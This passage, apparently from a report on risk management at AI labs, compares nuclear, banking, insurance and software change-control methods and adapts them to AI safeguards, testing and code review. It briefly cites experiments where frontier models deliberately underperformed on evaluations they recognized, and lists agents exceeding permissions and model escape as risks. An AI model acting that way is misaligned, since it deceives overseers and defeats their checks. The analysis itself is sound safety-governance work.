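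A few hundred recorded losses can still give a decent estimate of what an ordinary year will cost, which is what a budget needs. They are too few to estimate the loss expected once in a thousand years, which at a firm with forty losses a year is one loss in 40,000.

### Building a rare accident out of common failures

Nuclear engineers had even fewer accidents to count. In 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team began with an event such as a loss of outside power and drew a tree that branched at each safety system that had to work. For each system, they drew a second tree of the broken valves, failed pumps and human errors that could disable it. The team could then multiply the failure rates along the branches to estimate the frequency of an accident that had never happened at an American power plant.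 They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, and each of its two backup diesel generators fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 2,500, and the plant loses both grid and backup power about once in 50,000 years. Now suppose that one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both generators, such as contaminated fuel. The plant then loses both about once in 15,000 years. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded nearly all of the plant's generators.

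This method, probabilistic risk assessment, has a mixed record. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis found the approach sound but said WASH-1400 had greatly understated its own uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a stuck valve and operator confusion caused part of the core at Three Mile Island to melt. WASH-1400 had usefully warned that small leaks and human errors mattered more than the giant pipe break regulators had concentrated on, and from 1988 the NRC asked every plant to do a similar analysis. The method's estimates of how often cores melt are harder to trust. Three accidents have melted five commercial reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000, although those reactors differed a lot from the ones Rasmussen studied.

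A large language model consists of billions of numbers that training adjusts together. Nobody has a failure rate for any one of them, as engineers do for a valve, or a diagram of which ones must work to prevent a given harm. Researchers can identify some of what the numbers represent, but not nearly enough to draw a fault tree. Models also often fail because someone searched for words that would make them fail, rather than through wear and bad luck as valves do. Every copy of a model has the same weakness, so failures with a common cause are the norm. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety assurance specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI.

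The safeguards around a model are more promising, because a lab can measure how often a filter misses a dangerous request or a network barrier fails. But it would be wrong to multiply those rates as if the failures were independent. Someone who disguises a request well enough to fool the model may well fool the filter too. If the model refuses 99 dangerous requests in 100 and the filter catches 99 in 100, more than 1 in 10,000 may therefore get through, and an attacker can keep trying.

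### What clean tests can support

A lab can also test the whole model directly and count failures. If it finds none, it can use the statistical rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate.

If a model does something forbidden with probability *p* on each try, the chance that *n* independent tries all come out clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which for small *p* is close to *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run is about 3/*n*, since *e*<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05. After 3,000 clean tries, the lab can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If one of those tries fails, the lab can only say that the rate is below about 1 in 630.

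That is a weak claim for a popular product, because at a million conversations a day, a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 still allows nearly a thousand failures daily. To claim a rate below 1 in a million, the lab needs three million tests without a failure. Computers can run that many, so the number of tests is often the smaller problem.

The larger problem is that the arithmetic works only if the tests resemble real use. A lab that tests three thousand polite requests learns only how the model handles polite requests. Real users write things no tester imagined, and attackers search for the rare input that causes a failure. The model may also behave differently under test. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites experiments in which frontier models deliberately underperformed on evaluations they recognized.

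Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained in 1993 why testing cannot establish very high reliability. Their example was flight-control software, which has to fail less than once in a billion hours. They calculated that if we know only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing, the probability that it will run another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. They doubted that evidence of good engineering practice could make up for so much missing testing.

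An AI lab could run 10,000 copies of a model in parallel and finish the test in a little over eleven years. If it released a new model every four weeks, it would have replaced the tested model about 150 times by then.

### Bank regulators set generative AI aside

Banks have also checked mathematical models for decades, and that practice seems to fit AI. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance that banks should have people other than a model's builders challenge its assumptions and compare its forecasts with what happened. For a loan-grading model, a second-line specialist compares the forecasts with actual defaults.

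On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the revision partly to "significant advancements in modeling practices". Yet the new guidance excludes the most prominent of those advances, generative and agentic AI, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). For now, the regulators with the most practice at checking models have chosen not to tell banks how to check these. The OCC expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and says banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

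The agencies said they would issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described it as planned. Meanwhile, examiners were asking banks about their AI controls, including "kill switches", and relying on existing frameworks such as model risk management, although the agencies had just excluded generative AI from that framework. The FDIC later published its own request, but it concerned examinations of banks' information technology and mentioned agentic AI only as one of several emerging threats, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. There was no public sign of the joint request by late 2026.

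The OCC partly filled the gap on its own in November, when it gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use generative and agentic AI (OCC, 2026). The framework sorts uses by the potential consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given the system and how much human oversight there is, not by technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore rank above an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* describes four illustrative tiers with no scoring formula. The factors it lists include whether a decision can be reversed but not how often the system is likely to fail.

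An AI lab could adopt this sorting now, since it needs no loss history. It should also adopt two of the cautions that lawyers highlighted. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognizes that a one-time validation may be insufficient when updates or prompts can change a system's behavior. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. But the framework is not binding, and the OCC wrote it for companies that use AI in ordinary banking, where the worst case is usually a loss to the bank or its customers.

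### What insurers will cover

Insurers rely on loss histories, so their refusals to cover AI risks help show which of those risks lack one. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities tied to AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could attach to general liability policies from January 2026. A senior executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company but feared one model making the same mistake at thousands of companies at once, the same kind of problem as with the diesel generators.

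The exclusions are not universal. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, paying when a system falls short of a promised level of accuracy, because it can test the system and count the errors. Claims will also accumulate, and each settled suit gives insurers a figure to work with. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that American lawsuits over generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, though from almost nothing.

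Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer", and perhaps not even the whole industry, may have the capacity or expertise to insure it against a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies going public list even remote risks, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is. It is better evidence about the price of cover, because a company with billions in cash and nervous investors has strong reasons to buy insurance if someone will sell it.

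Private insurers also refused to fully cover nuclear utilities in the 1950s. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability and committed the government to cover damage beyond what private insurers would. The utilities now carry private insurance and must share the cost of any large accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. AI labs have no such arrangement.

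### Capability thresholds

A lab that uses a capability threshold tests whether its model could contribute to a harm at all, instead of estimating how often the harm will occur. The main advantage over a loss history is that the lab can do this before anyone is hurt. It can also write down in advance which safeguards a test result will trigger, much as a reactor's technical specifications define when the crew must shut it down.

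But a capability threshold covers only part of the risk. Two models with the same knowledge of virology pose different dangers if one lab gives access to anyone with a credit card and the other only to forty vetted scientists. Choosing the threshold also requires a judgment about how much risk is tolerable, even if nobody writes it down. This is why Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung still saw a use for rough risk estimates in setting thresholds.

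Test results are also better evidence that a model can do a dangerous task than that it can't, since a failure may only reflect poor testing. Anthropic chose caution when it faced this doubt with Claude Opus 4. A company behind its rivals would feel some pressure to be less cautious, so a second line should ask who decides when the tests are inconclusive.

### Scenario models and expert estimates

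Most industries have ways of thinking about accidents that have not happened. In 2023 Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten of them for companies that aim to build highly capable AI, drawing on finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. Some help people list dangers, and others help them trace causes. The bow tie diagram, for example, puts a feared event in the middle, its causes and preventive barriers on the left, and its consequences and remedies on the right. In the Delphi technique, experts give estimates separately, see one another's reasoning and revise. All ten can work with informed judgment in place of a loss history, so a small lab could start using them within a week. They are useful for finding overlooked dangers but poor at settling whether a danger is too large.

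In 2025, Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI proposed a way to connect such analysis to decisions. A developer first states how much risk it will tolerate, for example as a maximum annual chance of a certain amount of harm. It then models how that harm could occur and derives pairs of numbers. Each pair consists of a level on a test of the model's ability and the level that safeguards must reach once the model passes it. This gives a capability threshold with explicit reasoning. An auditor could check both numbers, but the link between the pair and the tolerated risk still depends on someone's estimate.

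SaferAI has since tried to supply those estimates for cybercrime. In December 2025 Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues published nine models of AI-assisted attacks. They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. A panel of experts, and language models simulating further experts, linked those quantities to scores on two hacking benchmarks, and a simulation combined the answers. The structure is close to that of WASH-1400, but it uses judgments where Rasmussen used failure rates.

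Some invented figures for a biological attack show how uncertain a scenario model's estimate can be. Suppose 20 groups a year try, one in 10 obtains what it needs, one in 20 of those makes something that works, and one in five of those uses it. The result is 0.02 attacks a year, or one in 50 years. If experts are wrong by a factor of three on each of the four numbers, always in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as one attack in 4,000 years or higher than one a year. Estimates of relative risk are more reliable, because an AI model that doubles the chance of success at one step doubles the expected number of attacks, whatever the other numbers are. So a lab can use a scenario model to compare safeguards with much more confidence than it can use one to conclude that a risk is acceptable.

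Experts can also be wrong about facts that are easy to check. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity for the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI could match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most did not expect an AI to do this until after 2030, but tests that spring suggested that an OpenAI model already had.

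This method works best for cyberattacks, because they happen constantly and insurers and police keep records of them. Estimators can at least compare their baseline with last year's ransomware payments, which they can't do for an engineered pandemic.

Mehta goes further and proposes safety buffers for AI labs, similar to bank capital. One formula multiplies a model's training compute by scores for its autonomy and its reach, each from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. Another adds up the hours that experts spend attacking the model, weighted by their access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1 and an hour with only public access as 0.2, and either counts for less if the tester lacks independence. A thousand hours of testing with public access are therefore worth 200 hours with full access. This weighting is useful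 when a lab advertises its testing hours without saying what the testers could see.

Mehta calls the access weights "illustrative placeholders" and defends the approach by noting that Basel's measures of risky assets are estimates too. For loans, though, regulators can compare the estimates with defaults. For operational risk, banks had data on real losses, and the Basel Committee still scrapped their models because the results varied too much. A buffer formula for AI starts with less data than the banks had. It would probably be fine for deciding which model gets more testing, but a supervisor who used it to approve a release would be giving invented weights too much authority.

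### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and developers of aircraft, oil platforms and trains later adopted it. A company states its main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with tests or analysis. The evidence can be of any kind, so the method appeals to people who have no accident record to draw on. AI researchers have sketched several types of argument, for example that a model cannot help with a serious cyberattack, or that other controls would contain it if it tried to do harm.

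Feakins and colleagues object that most of these sketches are qualitative and that most begin after a developer has finished the model, so they amount to saying that testers looked for problems and found none. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, argue that an engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and treat the tests as one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues also point to a sketch that places test evidence directly under a claim with no argument to connect the two. They warn about "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to approve a decision it has already made.

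In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. Nimrods had flown for more than thirty years, and people stopped looking for hazards because of that long clean record.

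A bank's expected-loss sum gives no guidance when the possible harm is the end of humanity, because any probability above zero multiplied by that harm outweighs everything else. Safety cases can avoid this problem by using the principle in British safety law that whoever owns a risk should keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A reviewer can then ask which further safeguards the owner considered and why it rejected them, without needing a probability. But the principle doesn't establish whether the remaining risk is small enough, and it leaves the judgment of what costs too much to a company that would bear little of the harm.

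### Which risks go where

Bank and utility risk tools work when harmful events are frequent, when next year's events will probably resemble last year's, and when no single event can ruin the company or many other people. An AI lab has many such risks because it sells subscriptions, stores customers' data and runs servers. A risk manager from a bank or utility could handle most of them with little retraining.

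| Risk at an AI lab | What the lab can count | Method that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud and stolen accounts | Many cases a year | Bank-style loss estimates and limits |
| Outages | Frequent incidents, each with a limited cost | Loss estimates, plus failure rates for equipment |
| Privacy leaks | Many small ones, few large ones | Loss estimates for an ordinary year, scenarios for a large leak |
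| Copyright and other lawsuits | A few cases of very uneven size | Scenarios and legal reserves |
| Errors in customers' work | Error rates in tests and in use | Sampling and the rule of three |
| Criminals using a model to hack | Attacks, but seldom the model's share in them | Scenario models, capability thresholds |
| Agents exceeding their permissions | A few recent incidents | Failure analysis of the barriers, safety cases |
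| Help with a biological weapon | No events | Capability thresholds, safety cases |
| A model escaping its developer's control | No full-scale events | Capability thresholds, safety cases |

Lawsuits fall between the two groups. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about a third of its revenue that year, to settle a copyright suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Data on small claims would not have predicted a settlement that large. Fraud may also move toward the group without a useful loss record, because criminals with better AI may not behave like last year's criminals.

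For risks in the top rows, such as outages, a second line can check the first line's figures against what happened. The bottom rows have no outcomes to check against, so the second line needs people who can argue about virology or network security with the researchers who ran the tests, and a lab that hires only bankers won't have them.

A risk without a loss record can also gain one if companies record their near misses. Since 1979 the NRC has run a program that analyzes incidents at reactors and calculates how close each one brought the plant to core damage, so a near miss gives engineers some of the information an accident would. AI labs could do the same with the agent incidents of 2026, which are the beginning of a loss record. Six companies with a few incidents each would learn more by pooling them, as banks do through ORX, and they could start at the regular meetings they promised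 in the Accord.

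## Approving frequent software changes

A lab might revise a safety case or a capability threshold a few times a year, but it changes its ordinary software all day, including its website, billing system, model filters and agent permissions. Some of those changes can do serious damage, and there are too many for a committee to discuss each one. Critics conclude that a company working at this pace has to give up bank-style controls. Banks are a good test of this claim because they also change their software constantly, and one supervisor has counted the results.

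### The board and the pipeline

Suppose a bank wants to change how its app calculates an overdraft fee. In the traditional process, the engineer files a ticket explaining the change, what could go wrong and how to undo it. A change manager then decides how risky the change is. Major changes go to the change advisory board, a committee from operations, security and the business units that typically meets once a week. The board approves the change, sends it back, or moves it to a date when it won't conflict with another team's work. Engineers then install it overnight or at a weekend, when few customers use the app.

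Under continuous delivery, a company releases software in small, frequent, largely automated steps. The engineer splits the fee change into several pieces and submits each as a pull request, a proposed edit to the main code. One colleague reads and approves it while computers run thousands of tests. If the tests pass, the system installs the new version for a small share of customers and monitors the error rate. It then either extends the new version to everyone or restores the old one. The whole process can take less than an hour.

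Both processes have controls. In each, someone other than the author approves the change, and the company keeps a record. The processes differ in how much the approver knows about the code, how long the change waits, and how many other changes go out with it.

### A million changes at British financial firms

In 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in Britain, published a review of how those firms change their technology. The FCA collected figures from 23 banks, insurers and other firms, which had made over a million changes to live systems in 2019. It also surveyed board members and held workshops.

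About 1.6% of the changes caused an incident. The main text reports 13,767 incidents, 14% of which affected customers, although an annex gives a total of nearly 20,000. Changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that customers noticed but 24% of those the firms rated high-severity. Technology change is therefore a serious risk for a bank, and some control over it is justified.

The change boards appeared to be a weak control. They approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected nothing all year. The firms made nearly 68,000 major changes, and 2,600 incidents followed, a rate of 3.8%. The FCA suggested that many boards were scheduling changes instead of testing whether they were sound. Scheduling is useful, but it doesn't require the power to reject changes.

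Firms rush emergency changes through with fewer checks, often to repair something that has just broken, yet 1.5% of them caused a new incident, slightly less than average. The FCA warned that staff might not log a second incident while one is already under way, so the true rate could be higher.

Firms that released smaller changes more often had fewer failures than firms with long release cycles. Most firms changed their core systems between once a month and once a quarter. Among firms that changed them at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated the installation. Firms with less old technology also did better, as did firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year. These results suggest that speed and governance need not conflict.

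### What the correlations can and cannot show

The best-known case against change boards comes from DORA, a research program now at Google that surveys people who build and run software. *Accelerate*, a book by DORA's founders, compared four approval arrangements, which are listed in *Management Practices for Software*, a set of notes on the book. Teams that relied on peer review or had no approval process performed better than teams that sent every change to an outside body. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance.

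DORA's *Streamlining change approval* summarizes later research, from 2019, that again found no evidence linking formal outside review to fewer failures. The researchers also found support for one explanation, which is that when approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which are more likely to break something. If a company responds to the failures by adding more approval, the batches get even larger.

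This explanation is plausible, but neither study was an experiment. Modern systems can allow a firm both to release often and to have few incidents. A firm may also set up a board after a bad outage, which would make boards more common where things already go wrong. Major changes are also more likely to fail in the first place, so the 3.8% rate is weak evidence about whether the boards helped.

An approval board can prevent many incidents even when approval is uncorrelated with failure rates. Suppose a bank requires board approval for changes to its old payment system but not for changes to its website. Without the board, 6% of payment changes would cause incidents, and the board cuts that to 3%. Website changes also cause incidents 3% of the time. Comparing the two rates would suggest that the board is useless, although it halves the incidents caused by payment changes.

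The evidence has other weaknesses. In DORA's surveys, the same person usually reports both how the team approves changes and how often they fail. The FCA's sample had 23 firms, and those that did more of their work using DevOps methods had a slightly higher failure rate. In DevOps, the people who write software also help run it. The FCA drew no conclusion from such a small sample.

DORA's 2025 report, which surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers, complicates the case for speed. It linked the use of AI tools to faster delivery but also to less stable software. A company can therefore release more often without getting better at catching its mistakes.

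We can be fairly confident that outside approval slows releases, since a change can wait up to a week for a weekly meeting. We can be much less confident that it prevents nothing. Both bodies of research also measured ordinary outages, so they provide almost no evidence about the rare change that could let an attacker reach a lab's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A large company could test this by dropping the board for a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing incidents between the two halves over a year.

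### Approving a type of change in advance

Regulated industries have long had ways to make routine changes without seeking approval each time. The nuclear version is probably the strictest. Under 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a utility can alter a reactor without the NRC's prior approval if the change stays within the safety analysis that supports the plant's license.

The utility's engineers start by asking whether the alteration affects a design function, meaning something the plant relies on for safety, or the way operators carry it out, or the calculations that show it works. An identical replacement bolt normally doesn't, and the matter ends there. If the alteration does affect one of these, the engineers check whether it requires a change to the technical specifications. They then work through eight questions. Would the change:

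1. make an accident in the safety analysis more than minimally more frequent?
2. make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely?
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse?
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse?
5. make possible a different type of accident?
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result?
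7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material?
8. depart from the method of calculation in the safety analysis?

If any answer is yes, the utility must obtain a license amendment before making the change. If every answer is no, it records its reasons, makes the change, and sends the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years. Suppose the utility wants to install new digital controls on both backup diesel generators. One software fault could then disable both at once, so the engineers would have to look hard at question 6.

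A lab could adapt these questions to the systems around its models. Question 8 is worth copying almost word for word. Under a rule like this, JPMorgan's trading unit would have needed outside permission to switch to a risk model that made its positions look less risky. A lab would likewise need outside permission to rewrite its own test for dangerous capabilities. But the nuclear rule compares each change against a detailed safety analysis, so a lab can't apply it without writing one first.

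The utility answers the questions itself, as the NRC (1997) noted in a staff paper. In 1999 the agency rewrote the rule, partly to give utilities what the NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* calls "some limited flexibility". Self-assessment can go wrong. Southern California Edison judged that it could install redesigned steam generators at its San Onofre plant without a license amendment for the design. In January 2012 a tube in one of them leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes. The company closed the plant for good in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency's inspectors had missed a chance in 2009 to question the company's reasoning, although a full review might also have missed the design flaw.

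AI medical devices present a problem closer to a lab's, because their makers want to keep retraining them. Ordinarily, a significant change to a device requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a 2022 law waives the new submission for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, provided the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan along with the original device. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that a change outside the plan can still require a new submission.

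*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes one such plan in use. Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The first version used only the scan, while the second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The first version is still used for patients without a lung measurement. The plan set the test in advance. The new version had to meet the original accuracy targets, and the developers had to rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more from the old version. Among 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease, the new version found 37 cases, compared with 34 for the old one, and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

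The new version passed, but the test was fairly lenient, with a ten-point margin equal to about eight of the 83 patients. The developers also reused the 300 patients from the test that led to the first version's authorization. The improvement, described in the study as modest, is too small to distinguish from chance. Even so, a lab could use the same design for the filter that blocks dangerous requests. It could retrain the filter every week, compare it with last week's version on a hidden set of attacks, release it only if it does at least as well, and keep the old version ready.

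Few device makers have taken up the offer. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts plans for 28 of 168 devices authorized in 2024, or 16.7%, so the share depends heavily on which devices are included. Uptake is probably low partly because a maker can plan only for changes it foresees, a limit that *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises about a similar European proposal. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. A lab can foresee retraining a filter, but probably not what its agents will be doing in a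 year.

The simplest way banks approve frequent changes is the standard change. A team shows that a task, such as renewing a security certificate or adding a server, is routine, and writes down the steps and how to reverse them. The change board approves that type of task once, and from then on the team only logs each instance. If the task starts causing incidents, the board can withdraw the approval. Many banks could use standard changes more than they do. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* describes a large bank that has spent a decade modernizing its software delivery but still takes releases to board meetings.

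### Stopping when failures add up

Approving changes in advance creates a risk that nobody notices when too many of them go wrong. Google's reliability engineers manage this risk with an error budget, an agreed allowance of failures. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets one out for an imaginary online game that releases new code every day. The team promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed, so if the game receives a million requests in four weeks, up to 1,000 can fail. Measured in time, the budget allows about 40 minutes of complete outage every four weeks.

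Releases go ahead as long as failures stay within the budget. If failures over the preceding four weeks exceed it, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. Any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget requires a written analysis of its causes. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes, so a halt cuts off their largest source.

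Like the 72-hour limit on running a reactor with a broken generator, the budget fixes the stopping point in advance. It also gives engineers a selfish reason to test carefully. Google Cloud (2018) treats a complete freeze as a last resort and suggests first moving some engineers from new features to reliability. A serious outage can still lead to a freeze. In one scenario, a service fails half its requests for an hour, and when nobody has found the cause after a week, the reliability team pauses new features until the outage drops out of the 30-day record.

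An AI lab should change two things before copying the policy. Under Thurgood's policy, disputes about the count go to the chief technology officer, who is usually also responsible for the release schedule. In a bank, someone in the second line would decide. The lab should also change what it counts. An error budget suits failures that a company can tolerate in small numbers, but no number of engineered pandemics is tolerable. A lab could instead count near misses, such as how often a barrier stops its agents from exceeding their permissions. If the number passed an agreed limit, the lab would stop giving agents new permissions until engineers had found out why.

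### A thousand changes and twenty slots

Suppose a lab makes 1,000 software changes a week, and its committee meets weekly for two hours and can hear 20 changes at six minutes each. If every change must go to the committee, the queue grows by 980 a week. After four weeks it holds 3,920 changes, enough to fill nearly four years of meetings. Hearing all 1,000 changes in one meeting would leave about seven seconds for each.

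The lab might bundle the changes into 20 packages of 50. If each change independently has the FCA's 1.6% chance of causing an incident, the probability that a package contains at least one bad change is 1 − 0.984<sup>50</sup>, or about 55%. When a package fails, any of its 50 changes could be the cause. This is the batch problem that DORA describes.

So the lab has to sort its changes into tiers. In the FCA's sample, nearly 7% of changes were major. At that rate, 68 of the lab's 1,000 changes would be major, still more than three times as many as the committee can hear. The lab needs to divide the major changes further, and the best test is probably whether it could undo the harm a change caused.

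| Tier | Changes a week | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, of a type the committee has approved once | 600 | Nobody individually; automated tests and a log |
| Ordinary | 332 | One colleague, plus the tests |
| Major, but easy to reverse | 48 | A specialist in the affected system, the same day |
| Major and hard to reverse, or weakening a safeguard | 20 | The committee |

The other measures reduce the harm from faults that get through. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 changes contain a fault that would cause an incident, and automated tests catch 24. The remaining 16 match the 1.6% rate. If the lab installs each change for 1% of customers first and its monitoring detects 12 of the faults at that stage, only four reach everyone. If the lab can also restore the old version in five minutes, instead of spending two hours writing a repair, customers lose about 99% less time than if all 16 faults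 had reached everyone and each had taken two hours to repair.

These invented figures make the method look better than it is. Tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for. A staged rollout reveals faults that appear quickly and often, so a fault that affects one customer in 100,000 will usually go unnoticed among the first 10,000. Rollback restores the software but can't reverse a payment or recover a stolen file. If a lab mistakenly gives its agents access to the open internet, it can remove the access in a minute, but that won't undo any copying or attacks the agents carried out in the meantime.

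Sorting a change into the wrong tier can defeat every other measure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company released new versions of its main program in stages but sent this more frequent type of update to everyone at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the crashed machines could not fetch the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

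The committee's 20 slots should therefore go to changes that delete data, widen access to model weights, loosen network limits on agents, or switch off a filter or log. The committee should also approve changes to the tests and the tiers themselves, because an engineer who can edit the definition of "standard" can approve any change. New models need separate checks, because testers must find out what a model can do before anyone can assign it to a tier. DORA itself keeps a role for the board in decisions that trade speed against business risk.

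### When AI writes the code

The second tier depends on a colleague reading each change with some care. AI tools now write code much faster than people can read it, and the best evidence of the consequences comes from one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year. They did so in ten months, and by then the company was labeling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

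Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment as before. Automated reviewers filled the gap, with their coverage rising from about 19% to 84%.

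The percentages understate the change. For every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025, about 11 went in without human review. Fifteen months later it was handling 310, and about 99 went in without human review, nine times as many. People were commenting on about 65 instead of 39, so they were doing more careful reading in total, but it covered a smaller part of the code.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss incidents and slow damage to the code. They studied only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and where developers chose when to start using them. For a lab, the flat reversal rate is only mildly reassuring, because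 developers won't reverse a change over a security hole they haven't found.

Reviewers elsewhere report similar strain. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in the summer of 2026. Of the developers who could compare with the time before AI tools, 60% said they now saw overly large changes more often, and 13% said less often. Similarly, 47% said they more often failed to review as thoroughly as they wanted, and 19% said less often. About half said the people submitting changes were more often unable to explain their own code. Only about 9% of the people invited answered, and overworked reviewers may have been especially keen to reply, or too busy to.

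Many companies hope that AI will also do the reviewing. In the same survey, 82% had used it for that, and most of those asked thought it had made their reviews better and faster. Yet users reported slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume than others did. Newman and colleagues suspect that this is because heavy workloads drive people to the tools. An AI reviewer also raises the problem of the two diesel generators with the same contaminated fuel, since a model that reviews its own code may miss the same mistakes it missed when writing it. A lab could use a different company's model for one of the two jobs, but models trained on similar data may miss the same mistakes too.

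There is less evidence about the labs' own code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and this rate held steady over the study. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate dropped below 30%. But the labs keep their most sensitive code private, and its review rate could be higher or lower.

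A lab that can't review every software change should decide in advance which ones may go in without a human reviewer, as He and colleagues advise companies to do. They also recommend tracking which code people no longer look at. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring engineers to work through an AI review of their code before they submit it to a person. A lab could also refuse changes above a certain size, since an engineer whose AI tool wrote 2,000 lines can ask the tool to split them into smaller changes.

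Internal audit can then check the changes that went in without human review. At the rates above, a lab with 1,000 changes a week would have about 320 of these, or nearly 1,300 a month. An auditor could draw 300 of them at random and have engineers from other teams read them in full, which would take 75 hours at 15 minutes each. If none of the 300 had a serious fault, the rule of three would put the rate of such faults in that month's unreviewed changes below about 1%. The lab would have this result while most of the code was still running.

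## Where to place the checks on training, internal use and release

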